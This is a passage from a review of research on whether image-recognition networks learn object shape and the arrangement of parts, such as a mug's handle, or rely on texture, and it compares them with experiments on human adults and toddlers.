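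The later paper *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel et al., 2026) separated information about where each patch is from information about what it contains. In high-scoring networks, the layout of positions remained intact into the deeper layers, while the description of each patch increasingly reflected the rest of the picture. Blocking the influence of other patches in the middle layers caused CSS to collapse. A network could in principle tell a cup from a pail this way, because the arc's position would still be available when the network determined what the arc was. ResNet-50, by contrast, mostly responds to which pieces are present.

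### Recognising an object from fragments of its outline

Whereas an anagram rearranges the parts and keeps the texture, another approach removes most of the contour without moving what remains. People can often join separate line fragments into a continuous outline, an ability called contour integration. They did so in Biederman's experiments when the gaps fell in the middle of lines.

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They started with photographs of 48 objects in 12 everyday categories and replaced each outline with small marks, at up to nine densities. Half of the people saw short line segments that followed the contour, and the other half saw round dots, which show where the contour runs but not its direction. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people then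 chose one of the 12 categories.

To get answers from the networks, the researchers translated ordinary ImageNet labels into the 12 categories, which was possible for 621 networks. As a second method, they trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal activity, using 120 other fragmented pictures at each density. The curves they fitted to the results for people and existing networks imply the following average accuracies, compared with 8% for guessing.

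| Marks shown, as a share of the maximum | People | Networks using their own labels | Networks with an extra classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With the fewest marks, the networks with an extra classifier did as well as people. But doubling the number of marks raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and these networks' by only 6. Networks using their own labels gained about 3 points. People and most networks did very well on complete outlines and colour photographs, so the difficulty came from the fragments, not the objects.

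People saw the same 48 objects at every density, starting with the most fragmented, so they may have improved partly through repetition. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested for this in a control experiment with ten more people. Training the extra classifier also gave the networks some practice, but it used only ten examples per category at each density.

#### More data or a different design?

The size of a network's training set best predicted its accuracy on fragments, with a correlation of 0.81. Computation per picture had a correlation of 0.33, and the type of network mattered less than either. Networks began to approach human accuracy only when they had trained on about 5 billion images, thousands of times as many as ImageNet contains. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, came close to human accuracy without an extra classifier.

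*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment more sceptically, with all the networks remaining far below human performance. The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because GPT-4o was not one of the 1,038 networks. The result suggests that most types of network remain substantially worse than people even with the largest training sets.

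Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that more data will not be enough for convolutional networks that pass information in one direction only. Kayyam attributes their preference for texture to their design and argues that they need new ways to combine information across the picture. The anagram results offer some support, since vision transformers got all the highest scores. But the ordinary ViT-B/16, also a transformer, got only five more pairs right than ResNet-50. Attention seems to let a network relate distant parts without ensuring that it learns to do so.

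There is also evidence that convolutional networks can learn part of the skill. Doshi (2025) reports that standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects do not group aligned edges into contours as people do, but can learn to with further training on that task. Grouping edges is simpler, however, than recognising how an object's parts fit together.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also found that both people and networks did better with line segments than with dots, and that the advantage was larger in networks trained on more data. They interpret this as contour integration, but a simpler explanation is possible. A segment gives the local direction of the contour even if nothing connects it to its neighbours, so a network could gain something by counting how many segments point each way, without tracing the outline.

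### Silhouettes filled with small crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a comparison in *iScience* that was less favourable to recent networks. They tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 pictures in 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a surface pattern, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but not its usual outline.

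No network matched people's pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette was available. Networks trained on pictures and text were more like people on the whole than the other networks were, but not when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or showed only that shape. ABC Color, citing the journal, reports that Biyu He said current models are not fully like humans despite having trained on enormous numbers of photographs taken by people.

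In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People could still name the objects and animals, but most of the networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that these networks mistook silhouettes of cats and butterflies for crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail.

These results may differ from the near-human scores on anagrams because the two tests leave different information in the picture. A network must use the arrangement of parts to solve an anagram, but it can still see painted eyes, ears and inner contours. A silhouette has none of these, so even a network that combines inner details well may have little information to use. Cutler and colleagues found a similar difference with computer models of objects. Networks named the shape more often when the models were shaded than when they appeared as flat silhouettes.

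The crosses may also lead a network to a wrong answer, because a grid of them looks like a crossword, which is one of the ImageNet categories. The squares in an anagram have to fit both a wolf and an elephant, so they shouldn't consistently favour either. The anagram test also accepted only nine animals as answers, so "crossword puzzle" would not have counted even if it had the highest score. A network could therefore do well on anagrams and still call a cat filled with crosses a crossword.

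The two studies also compared networks with people differently. Doshi and colleagues used a single score, on which a few of the 86 networks nearly matched people. Kato and colleagues asked whether any network matched people across several kinds of picture. A network could match people on pictures that show inner details but do worse than them on silhouettes, and so fail this broader comparison.

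## Studies of the inside of networks: is there a handle detector?

Recognition tests record only a network's answer, so they can't show whether a network that classifies a mug as a bowl lacks information about the handle or doesn't use it. To find out, researchers examine the activity of units inside the network, or switch units off and see how the answer changes.

### Units that follow a rotating mug

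The most direct search for a handle detector is an experiment in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*. Members of a Vanderbilt University laboratory wore cameras and filmed themselves turning household objects and toys, 30 in each of 12 categories, with mugs and cups as separate categories. The researchers took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its output layer on the 12 categories. They then showed it a 20-second video of a mug turning twice about its vertical axis and recorded the activity of the 2,048 units in the last layer before the output.

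In each turn, the handle sticks out to one side, passes in front of the mug, sticks out to the other side and passes behind. A unit that responds to a handle at the side should therefore become active four times in the video. To find such units, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at a given rate. If a(t) is a unit's activity in frame t and the video has T frames, the quantity they needed was

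F = Σ a(t) e^(−2πi · 4t/T), summed over all frames.

F is large if the activity rises and falls four times, and zero if it stays constant. Its angle in the complex plane shows when the peaks occur. Some units were active when the handle was at the side and others when it was in front of the mug or behind it. Other units stayed active throughout, and some never became active.

The researchers ranked the units by the size of F and silenced them in that order, setting their activity to zero while the network classified ImageNet photographs. The score for "mug" fell much faster than when they silenced units at random. The score for "cup" fell too, but the score for "car" fell no faster than under random silencing. Most of the top 20 or so units were active when the handle was visible. Silencing only these lowered the network's probability for "mug" and slightly raised its probability for "cup",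 as expected if the units help to tell mugs from cups by the handle.

The probability for "cup" could have risen without the network finding more evidence for a cup, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the only two scores are 3 for "mug" and 2 for "cup", which softmax turns into 73% and 27%. If silencing the units lowers the scores to 2 and 1.5, the probabilities become 62% and 38%, so the probability for "cup" rises although its score falls. The result still suggests that these units favour "mug" over "cup".

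### What silencing a unit can prove

The network calculates its score for "mug" by multiplying the activity of each unit in the last layer before the output by a weight and adding the results. Silencing a unit in that layer with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.1 therefore lowers the score by 0.2. This proves that the unit contributed to the score for that photograph, which a linear probe can't show.

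It doesn't show what made the unit active. When the handle turns to the side, the mug's outline also becomes wider and less symmetrical, so a unit that responded to width would become more and less active at the same points in the rotation. The method also found strongly oscillating units for a car, which has no such handle but looks longer from the side than from the front. A stricter test would be to silence the same units for mugs whose handles are hidden, where the score should hardly change if they detect handles. Another would be to check whether the units respond to the handles of jugs and pails.

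A silencing experiment with no effect is also hard to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. In the Toybox experiment, silencing the most prominent units left much of the mug's score intact, and the researchers concluded that groups of units represent an object's features together. Even if some units respond to handles, no single unit is the network's only handle detector.

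### How many parts have a detector?

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) searched for detectors of 105 parts, such as wheels, heads and wings, from 16 kinds of object, none of them a mug. Their main network was AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet and then trained further to locate objects.

The researchers compared the places where each filter responded most strongly with the labelled positions of the parts. They made a match easier to find by using one program to adjust the position and size of each region to fit the part better, and another to search for the best combination of filters. They scored each combination by its average precision, which approaches 100 only if the filters find nearly every example of a part and rarely respond to anything else.

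The network had detectors for 34 of the 105 parts by their standard, which was a score above 30. The results differed greatly between parts of the same object.

| Object | A part with a good detector | A part without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Wheel (64) | Handlebar (10) |
| Bottle | Body (87) | Cap (11) |
| Horse | Torso (72) | Ear (7) |

For 71 of the parts, some combination of filters detected more than half of the examples, but many of these also often responded to other things. A network could similarly have filters that respond to most handles without having a reliable handle detector.

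Larger parts tended to have better detectors, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's size and its detector's score. Wheels and human heads were exceptions, with good detectors even when they covered only about a fifth of the object. To see whether these parts were especially useful, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out each part and measured how far the object's score fell. For bicycles, only blacking out the wheel lowered the score much, and in general the parts that caused larger drops tended to have better detectors (a correlation of 0.65).

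The researchers suggest that a network relies more on parts that are visible in many photographs and look similar from one object to the next. Car wheels, for example, mattered more than bus wheels, which are often hidden in the photographs. Mug handles are common, but they are small and vary in shape. The experiment can't fully separate a part's usefulness from its size, because blacking out a large part removes more of the picture. Blacking out a part also leaves its outline visible, so the experiment may underestimate how much the network uses the part's shape.

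In a second experiment, people looked at the ten images that activated a filter most for each kind of object. They judged that 7% of AlexNet's 256 final filters responded consistently to a part of a given object. Another 10% responded to something else on the object, such as a colour or a piece of a part, and 3% to the background. One filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, so calling it a wheel detector would be misleading.

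Part detectors were rare in AlexNet, but they were much more likely than a typical filter to affect its score for an object. On average, only nine filters made a clear difference to the score for a given object, and about four of them were part detectors. Silencing the nine lowered the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while silencing all the others lowered it only to 40.4.

The average detection score also depended on the training task. It was 24.2 for the network trained to locate objects, 23.2 for one trained only to label whole images, and 18.1 for one trained to recognise scenes such as beaches. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that networks learn parts to the extent that their task requires them. This agrees with the theory that a network may not learn the handle when an easier cue is available.

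### From parts to an object

A network needs to combine its part detectors to recognise a mug. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the connections between units to study how networks can do this. They describe a car detector that takes input from detectors for wheels and windows, and a dog-head detector that takes input from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each position it covers, so it can in principle respond to windows above wheels without responding to wheels above windows. A cup detector could likewise have positive weights for a loop beside a cylinder and negative weights for a loop over the top, which would distinguish a cup from a pail.

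But a car unit that adds up evidence from wheels and windows may also respond strongly to one of them alone, or to both in the wrong places, and finding the connections doesn't rule this out. Individual examples also don't show how common such detectors are. AI Impacts quotes the car example in *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* but considers it an open question how far networks learn concepts that people can understand.

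### Retraining the last layer on circles and squares

A linear probe combines the activity of many units, so it doesn't require any single unit to match a part. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used probes to find shape information in a ResNet-50, though this information often had no effect on the network's answer when texture conflicted with shape. The probes could have succeeded using only local shape. The curve of a handle might be enough to indicate "mug" without any information about where the handle was attached.

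Baker and colleagues designed their 2020 experiments to separate local from global shape. They replaced AlexNet's output layer with a two-answer layer, "circle" or "square", and trained it on thousands of outlines of different sizes and positions. In one version they trained only the new layer, which amounts to a linear probe, and in the other they trained the whole network. Both versions learned the task, with error rates of 1.7% and 1.0% respectively.

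The researchers then tested both versions of the network on eight figures whose local and global shapes conflicted: squares made of small half-circles and circles made of small corners. A person would see bumpy squares and jagged circles. Both versions classified six of the eight figures by their local pieces. The two exceptions were circles with very small corners. Letting every weight change made no difference to the answers, so it hadn't made the network sensitive to global shape.

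The training task also didn't require global shape, since curves and straight lines were enough to solve it. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues therefore made the local pieces uninformative by building both circles and squares from lines, squiggles, clouds and stars. AlexNet learned to tell the two shapes apart almost perfectly, and it now classified six of the eight test figures by their global shape. VGG-19 did so for four.

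Further tests suggested that AlexNet had still not learned the whole shape:

- When the researchers broke four figures into separate fragments, destroying the circle or square, the network gave the same answers as before with about the same confidence.
- When they arranged short lines in a circle or square but turned each line at random, it got 1,350 of 1,369 circles right but only 59 of 1,369 squares. It was answering "circle" almost every time.
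- It called a circle made of larger corners a square, with 85% confidence.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the second round of training gave more weight to filters covering larger stretches of contour. These filters smooth over a small cloud or corner but don't encode how the stretches fit together. They probably existed already, because training only the last layer worked about as well as training the whole network. On this account, a network could learn to recognise a mug's handle drawn in dots and still not detect which side of the mug it was on.

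The experiments used few test figures and old networks. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images classified nearly everything as a circle, so its results reveal little about what it had learned. Circles and squares also have no distinct parts like a body and a handle, so the results are only indirect evidence about part arrangement.

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) is more positive about the same generation of networks. It reports that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and to the edge properties in Biederman's theory, such as whether lines are straight or parallel. The networks also predicted people's judgements of shape on several sets of images. These findings are compatible with Baker's, because a network can measure the curve of a contour precisely without representing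 how all the contours are arranged.

### Features spread across many units

A network could represent handles separately from other features even if no single unit does. Suppose one unit's activity is h + g and another's is h − g, where h measures the handle and g the glaze. Silencing either unit would disrupt information about both the handle and the glaze. But with both units intact, a later layer could recover h by averaging their activities and g by halving the difference.

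In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for this kind of organisation in recent image networks. They used scenes redrawn in many artistic styles, so that every test picture had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. They then tried to split each network's activity into a content part (objects, shape and layout) and a style part (texture and colour).

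To measure the split, they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each portion. If the split worked, pictures of the same scene would be much more common among the neighbours in the content portion, and pictures in the same style among those in the style portion. The table gives these ratios for Swin-Base, a vision transformer. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| How the activity could be divided | Same scene, content versus style portion | Same style, style versus content portion |
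|---|---|---|
| Into separate groups of units | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Into combinations of units at right angles to each other | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Into more general linear combinations | 5.3 | 16.1 |

Individual units mixed content and style almost completely, but combinations of units separated them well. The separation was imperfect, as the nearest neighbour in the style portion still showed the same scene 69% as often as the nearest neighbour in the content portion. Other vision transformers and most of the convolutional networks gave similar results, though the style portion worked poorly in ResNets. Tests with silhouettes and cue-conflict images confirmed that the content portion reflected shape and the style portion reflected texture.

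This is good evidence that recent networks hold shape information in a usable form, but not that they use it, because the researchers did not test whether the networks could still name objects with the content portion removed. They suggest that experiment as a next step. "Content" also includes much more than shape, and a network could tell scenes apart without recording a handle.

Sparse autoencoders, a kind of dictionary method, are meant to make finer distinctions. They learn a long list of directions in a network's activity and describe each image as a sum of only a few of them, so that ideally each direction matches one understandable feature. If a direction were active when a handle was present, researchers would need to test, as with the Toybox units, whether it responded to the handle itself and whether removing it changed the network's answer.

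Other work looks for features that many networks share. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarities between objects in 162 models into a small set of dimensions and counted how often each recurred. The widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret and depended more on what the images meant. Neither the models' designs nor their training data explained which dimensions recurred. A shared dimension that grouped mugs with jugs could equally reflect their handles or the fact that both hold liquids.

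### Similarity to brain activity

Networks predict activity in the brain's visual areas quite well, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that the two recognise objects in similar ways. If so, networks might share people's sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (preprint, August 2026) argues instead that the representations networks share with the brain resemble texture. It points out that making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably improve their predictions of brain activity.

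Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who looked at photographs of objects, the same objects cut out from their backgrounds, and synthetic pictures that kept each photograph's texture but showed no recognisable object. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how much brain activity differed between the two pictures, and did the same for the activity of five networks. They then used the networks' differences to predict the brain's, and tested the predictions on new people and new pictures.

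When people looked at ordinary photographs, the networks' responses to the texture pictures predicted the people's brain activity almost as well as the networks' responses to the photographs did. This held for a vision transformer and four convolutional networks. A network could therefore score well on brain similarity without representing a mug's handle as a part. The photographs appeared in rapid succession, for only a tenth of a second each, so the recordings may have missed slower processing of shape.

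The brain regions may be a poor standard for global shape. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) found that regions selective for object categories did not distinguish photographs from scrambled versions with the same features. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks were similarly insensitive. People easily see the difference, so their sensitivity to arrangement must depend on something this measurement did not detect.

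Saha and colleagues found that the content portion of a network's activity predicted higher visual regions better than the style portion did, while the style portion better predicted early regions. This seems to conflict with the texture account. The finding and the account could both be right if the shared information consists largely of local shapes, which survive a change of artistic style and may partly survive scrambling.

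How similar a network seems to a brain also depends on which is used to predict the other. Researchers at York University in Canada tested whether monkeys' neurons could predict the units of image networks (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*). The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' features. This imbalance did not appear between two monkeys' neurons. So a network that predicts the brain well may still recognise mugs partly by features that the brain doesn't have.

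### Whether the handle is unlearned or unused

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have probably learned something about the handle, if "handle" means a curved loop, a piece of local shape. The Toybox units mostly followed the handle's appearance, and silencing them lowered the score for "mug". The probes of ResNet-50 found shape information that a conflicting texture overrode. The network uses the handle when other cues agree and often ignores it when they don't, so "learns but does not use" is a little too strong. The poor detectors for bicycle handlebars suggest that the network may also represent such small parts poorly.

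If a handle is defined as a part attached to the side of a cylinder, AlexNet and VGG-19 are better described as failing to learn it. Retraining all of AlexNet's weights did not make it sensitive to how contours fit together. ResNet-50 probably fails to learn it too, given its low score on visual anagrams.

Neither description fits the best vision transformers trained with captions or without labels. When Doshi and colleagues limited the exchange of information between distant patches, these networks became much worse at naming animals in anagrams, so they had learned to use arrangement. It is less certain whether they do the same with mugs. One could test this directly by finding the combination of units that separates cups from pails in one of these networks, removing it, and checking whether the network begins to confuse the two.

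## Learning experiments: what people and networks pick up from the same new categories

An adult who has used mugs for years and a network trained on ImageNet have learned from very different material. If one relies on the handle and the other on the glaze, the reason may be how they learn or what they have seen. It is also hard to say how well each cue predicts the label in real photographs. Experimenters can avoid both problems by inventing new categories. They decide which cues go with which label and how often, teach the categories, and then separate the cues to see which ones the learner picked up.

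### A planted pixel

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added artificial cues to CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes and horses. They tried three cues:

- **Black and white specks:** each pixel had a 3–6% chance of turning black or white, and the percentage depended on the category.
- **Added noise:** the brightness of every pixel shifted by a random amount, whose average depended on the category.
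- **A single pixel:** one of the 50,176 pixels changed, at a position and in a colour typical of the category.

The researchers took two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on these pictures. The networks were almost perfect on new photographs with the right cue, but close to chance on photographs without it. When the researchers swapped the specks or pixels between categories, accuracy was at or below chance, because the networks named the category that the cue had marked in training. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019) used exactly the same noise or pixel for every photograph in a category, and there swapping the cues reduced accuracy to zero.

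The planted pixel predicted the category better than anything else in the photographs. It allowed nearly 100% accuracy, while a network trained on the unaltered pictures got about 90% right. The network therefore relied on the most predictive cue, even though that cue was tiny, so the small size of a mug's handle can't be the whole reason a network fails to use it. The pixel always had roughly the same position and colour, whereas handles vary in position, thickness and curve.

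Even when only 90% of the training photographs contained the pixel, accuracy on photographs without it fell to about 70%, compared with 90% after ordinary training.

In another version, only three of the ten categories had an identifying pixel. The network learned the other seven from the photographs themselves, with nearly 90% accuracy, but still relied on the pixel for the three that had one. A network can therefore use different kinds of cue for different categories in the same training, and learning to use shape for zebras or horses wouldn't ensure that it used shape for mugs.

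Even after the network had learned all ten categories from unaltered photographs, further training with the pixel reduced its accuracy without the pixel to near chance. Malhotra and colleagues describe this as unlearning, but accuracy alone can't establish that, and they didn't test whether the network still held information it no longer used.

Malhotra and colleagues partly fixed this by replacing the network's first layer with fixed filters that respond to edges, modelled on cells in the visual cortex. Swapping or removing the specks or the pixel then made little difference, though the added noise still hurt performance somewhat. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from about 95% to 70%, partly because the new version worked without colour. The filters mostly blocked the planted cues before the network could learn them, but the researchers point out that a coarser cue would get through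 and the network would use it.

### Visible cues that people miss

People would find it hard to tell those noise patterns apart, so a comparison with people needs cues they can see. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, made pictures of 30 to 55 coloured patches, grouped into five horizontal or vertical bars. Each of five categories had its own shape, defined by the arrangement of the bars. The number, size and colour of the patches varied so that no accidental detail identified the category.

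Each category also had a second cue. Depending on the task, this was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Twenty-five people did each task. In training, they saw 300 pictures for one second each, chose a category for each one and were told whether they were right. The researchers then tested them on pictures that had both cues, the shape of one category with the second cue of another, the shape alone, or the second cue alone with the bars scattered. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

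At first, either cue was enough to identify every training picture. People's average accuracy on new pictures with both cues ranged from 70% to 89%. In three tasks, the second cue was a patch, a bar's colour or the patch size. In these tasks, people did about as well when the cues conflicted, choosing the category that matched the shape. With the second cue alone, they scored 20–24%, no better than guessing. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet did well with the second cue alone. It had learned something about the shapes in these three tasks, but when the cues conflicted, it chose the shape's category no more often than chance.

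A learner without preferences would produce neither result. Malhotra and colleagues modelled such a learner, which counts how often each feature value occurs in each category and adds one to every count. In a simplified case with 60 pictures per category, five shapes and five colours, it gives a category's own shape a probability of 61/65 and each other shape 1/65, and does the same for colours. A picture with the shape of category A and the colour of category B is equally likely under A and B, and 61 times less likely under each of the other three categories. The learner therefore gives A a probability of 61/(61 + 61 + 3), or 49%.

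The researchers then removed the shape from a fifth of the training pictures by scattering the bars, but kept the second cue in all of them. The shape still identified the category whenever it was present, so its cue validity was unchanged, but its category validity fell to 0.8. Someone who used only the shape and guessed on the remaining pictures would be right 84% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while using only the second cue would give 100%. People still followed the shape in the same three tasks and scored 18–24% with the second cue alone. The network now relied almost entirely on the second cue.

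The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When shape and colour were equally good cues, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was missing from some pictures, 7 of another 25 people relied on shape and 18 on colour. Hardly anyone learned both cues.

Training that increases shape bias didn't make the network behave like people. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the tasks with a ResNet-50 already trained on restyled photographs. It used the bars' arrangement more than before, but when the second cue was the better predictor, it relied more on that cue. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. The frozen layers evidently still carried information about the second cue. But the new last layer replaced the old one, so any shape bias that depended on the old layer was lost.

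#### When there is no shape to learn

People might have missed the other cues only because they could already answer from the shape. To test this, the researchers scattered the bars in every picture and taught each new group of ten people with only one cue.

| The only cue to the category | People's accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 99% |
| Average size of the patches | 52% |
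| Colour of one bar | 21% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17% |

The network learned all four. People were still at chance on the last two when, in another experiment, they were told what to look for, shown examples, given three seconds per picture and offered a bigger bonus, so their difficulty wasn't in discovering which feature mattered. They could also see the patches. In a pilot study, people remembered where a highlighted patch was and clicked on that spot in another picture, typically missing by a quarter of the patch's width.

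Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloads people's memory. To find out which bar colour goes with a category, a person has to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with those in earlier pictures. A network has no such limit, and it also had far more training, going through 2,000 pictures repeatedly until it stopped improving. The researchers accept that some people might learn the patch-size cue with much more training.

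The results are weaker evidence for a preference for shape itself than the first experiments suggest. People easily learned the colour of the whole figure, which isn't shape, and the details they missed were ones they had to pick out from several similar ones. A mug's handle is also a small part, but it has a distinctive form and usually sits at the side, so people might learn it much more easily than the colour of one bar among five.

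### Relations between parts

The shapes in those tasks were arrangements of bars, so people who learned them were learning how parts relate to one another. People may learn these relations because they are good guides to an object's category, and learning to classify objects teaches people to use them. If so, networks trained to classify objects should also learn to use them.

*Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify* (Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues, 2023) compared people's behaviour with the internal activity of convolutional networks trained on large sets of objects. Lengthening a mug's handle might alter a picture as much as moving the handle to the top, but only the move changes how the parts relate. When the researchers precisely controlled the deformations, the number of changed relations best predicted people's behaviour, while the networks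 were equally sensitive to all the changes.

The team also trained networks on data in which only relations identified the category, but this didn't make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* draws a more optimistic conclusion about what such networks can learn about spatial relations. Both views could be right, because a network may learn the relations its task requires without becoming sensitive to relations in other objects. For example, a network that learned to tell cups from pails by the position of the handle might still miss the position of a teapot's spout.

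Malhotra and colleagues conclude that people notice relations because they work out what object in the world produced the image, and treat a changed relation as a changed object. The results are good evidence that learning to classify isn't enough to make a convolutional network sensitive to relations, but less direct evidence for this explanation of why people are. The results also don't extend to the vision transformers that scored well on visual anagrams.

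### Sorting things and predicting their features

People can learn about categories by classifying items or by inferring their features. In a classification task, people see an item and name its category. In an inference task, they see the category's name and all but one of the item's features, and predict the missing feature. Yamauchi and Markman (1998), in *Category Learning by Inference and Classification*, compared people who learned through either task or a mixture of both to find out how the task affects the categories people form.

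Different knowledge helps with each of the two tasks, as the invented set of 40 mugs and 60 other vessels shows. The speckled glaze helps with classification because only mugs have it. But knowing that a vessel is a mug doesn't change the best guess about whether it is speckled, which is still "no", because most mugs aren't. Knowing the category is more useful for predicting a handle. The best guess is "handle" for a mug, which is right 90% of the time, and "no handle" for anything else, which is right 70% of the time. Someone who has to predict features also has a reason to learn that mugs have open tops, although this doesn't help with classification.

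Chin-Parker and Ross found the same difference in two experiments, reported in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference* (2002). People who learned by classifying became strongly sensitive to how diagnostic a feature was. When diagnosticity was held constant, they did not respond to whether an item had the features typical of its category. People who learned by predicting features were less sensitive to diagnosticity and did respond to typical features. Chin-Parker and Ross compared the tasks again in a 2004 article, *Diagnosticity and prototypicality in category learning*.

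Training a network on labels resembles the classification task, and training it to fill in missing pieces of an image resembles the inference task. This is only an analogy, because these experiments tested people, not networks. The analogy fits the theory of Pan and colleagues, in which a network that fills in missing pieces learns more of a category's features than one trained on labels alone.

The analogy is weak in at least two ways. A network that fills in patches usually doesn't receive the category's name, so it can complete a handle from the visible half without learning that handles go with mugs. It also has to fill in the glaze and the table underneath, which rewards it for learning about texture and background. The generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested are a closer match because they model what an image looks like given its label.

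### Teaching toddlers names for shapes

Adults already prefer shape, so experiments with toddlers are more informative about where the preference comes from. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) studied 17-month-olds. Unlike the older children in the dax experiment, children this age don't yet systematically extend a new name to objects of the same shape.

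Eight toddlers came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and learned four invented names, such as "wif" and "zup". Each name referred to two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours and materials. The experimenter played with each pair for five minutes and named each object at least ten times. Another eight toddlers had no training.

In week eight, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, said its name and asked for another. The toddlers chose from three new objects, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. Trained toddlers chose the matching shape 88% of the time and untrained ones 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. In week nine, the names and objects were all new, and the figures were 70% and 34%. The trained toddlers had therefore learned something about names in general, beyond the four the experimenter taught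 them.

The trained toddlers also learned object names faster outside the laboratory. According to checklists that parents filled in, they gained an average of 41 in about eight weeks, while the other toddlers gained 14. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

A second experiment, with 24 toddlers in three groups of eight, made it less likely that the weekly visits had worked simply by encouraging parents to teach more words. One group had the same training as before. In another, two of the names went with a colour and two with a texture. The third group played with the same-shaped pairs but never heard names for them. The toddlers who had learned names for shapes extended new names by shape 65% of the time. The other two groups were at chance, and they also learned new words more slowly at home.

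Random assignment to groups makes this good evidence that the training caused the change, though the groups were small and the vocabulary measure relied on parents' reports. Playing with objects of the same shape wasn't enough to produce a general preference. The shapes in each pair were identical, as in the dax experiment, so the task was easier than recognising a new mug.

### Teaching networks in the same way

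Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, adapted this experiment for networks. They varied the number of categories and the number of examples in each. Every category had one shape, with colours and textures assigned at random. One small network received each object as a code of 60 ones and zeros, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. A small convolutional network received pictures of coloured polygons. To test a network, the researchers gave it a new object and three others that matched it in shape, colour or texture respectively, then checked which of the three produced the most similar internal activity.

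| Learner | Training set | Choice of the matching property for new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers, Smith and colleagues | 4 names, 2 objects each | 70% |
| Network given codes | 4 names, 3 objects each | 80% |
| Convolutional network | 8 names, 6 pictures each | 75% |
| Convolutional network taught names for colours | 2 names, 3 pictures each | 73% (colour) |

Networks can therefore learn to prefer shape from very few examples if only shape predicts the name. The convolutional network needed 48 pictures for shape but only six for colour, which it can read from a single pixel of the object. This agrees with the theory that networks learn simple cues more easily. The comparison with toddlers is rough, because the toddlers had more than a year of experience with other objects, and the convolutional network went through its pictures up to 400 times.

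Feinman and Lake also trained 20 networks to name shapes, colours and textures at once, in proportions based on children's early words. Networks whose choices by shape increased faster also learned shape names faster, with a correlation of 0.76. An earlier study of eight children found a correlation of 0.81. But in the networks, getting better at telling shapes apart would raise both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that a preference for shape speeds up learning. The experiment with toddlers is stronger evidence that it does.

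Training on ImageNet can produce a preference for shape over colour, even though its categories aren't defined by shape alone. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed an ImageNet-trained Inception network sets of three objects, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar clamp. In 97% of such sets collected from the web, the network's internal activity for the first object was closer to its activity for the object of the same shape than for the object of the same colour. On photographs of objects from Linda Smith's laboratory, with more varied backgrounds, the figure was 68%.

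To see how the preference developed, Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of the network from different random starting weights. On the laboratory photographs, the copies chose the matching shape 45% of the time on average at the start of training and 63% at the end. The final figures varied between copies, although all were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

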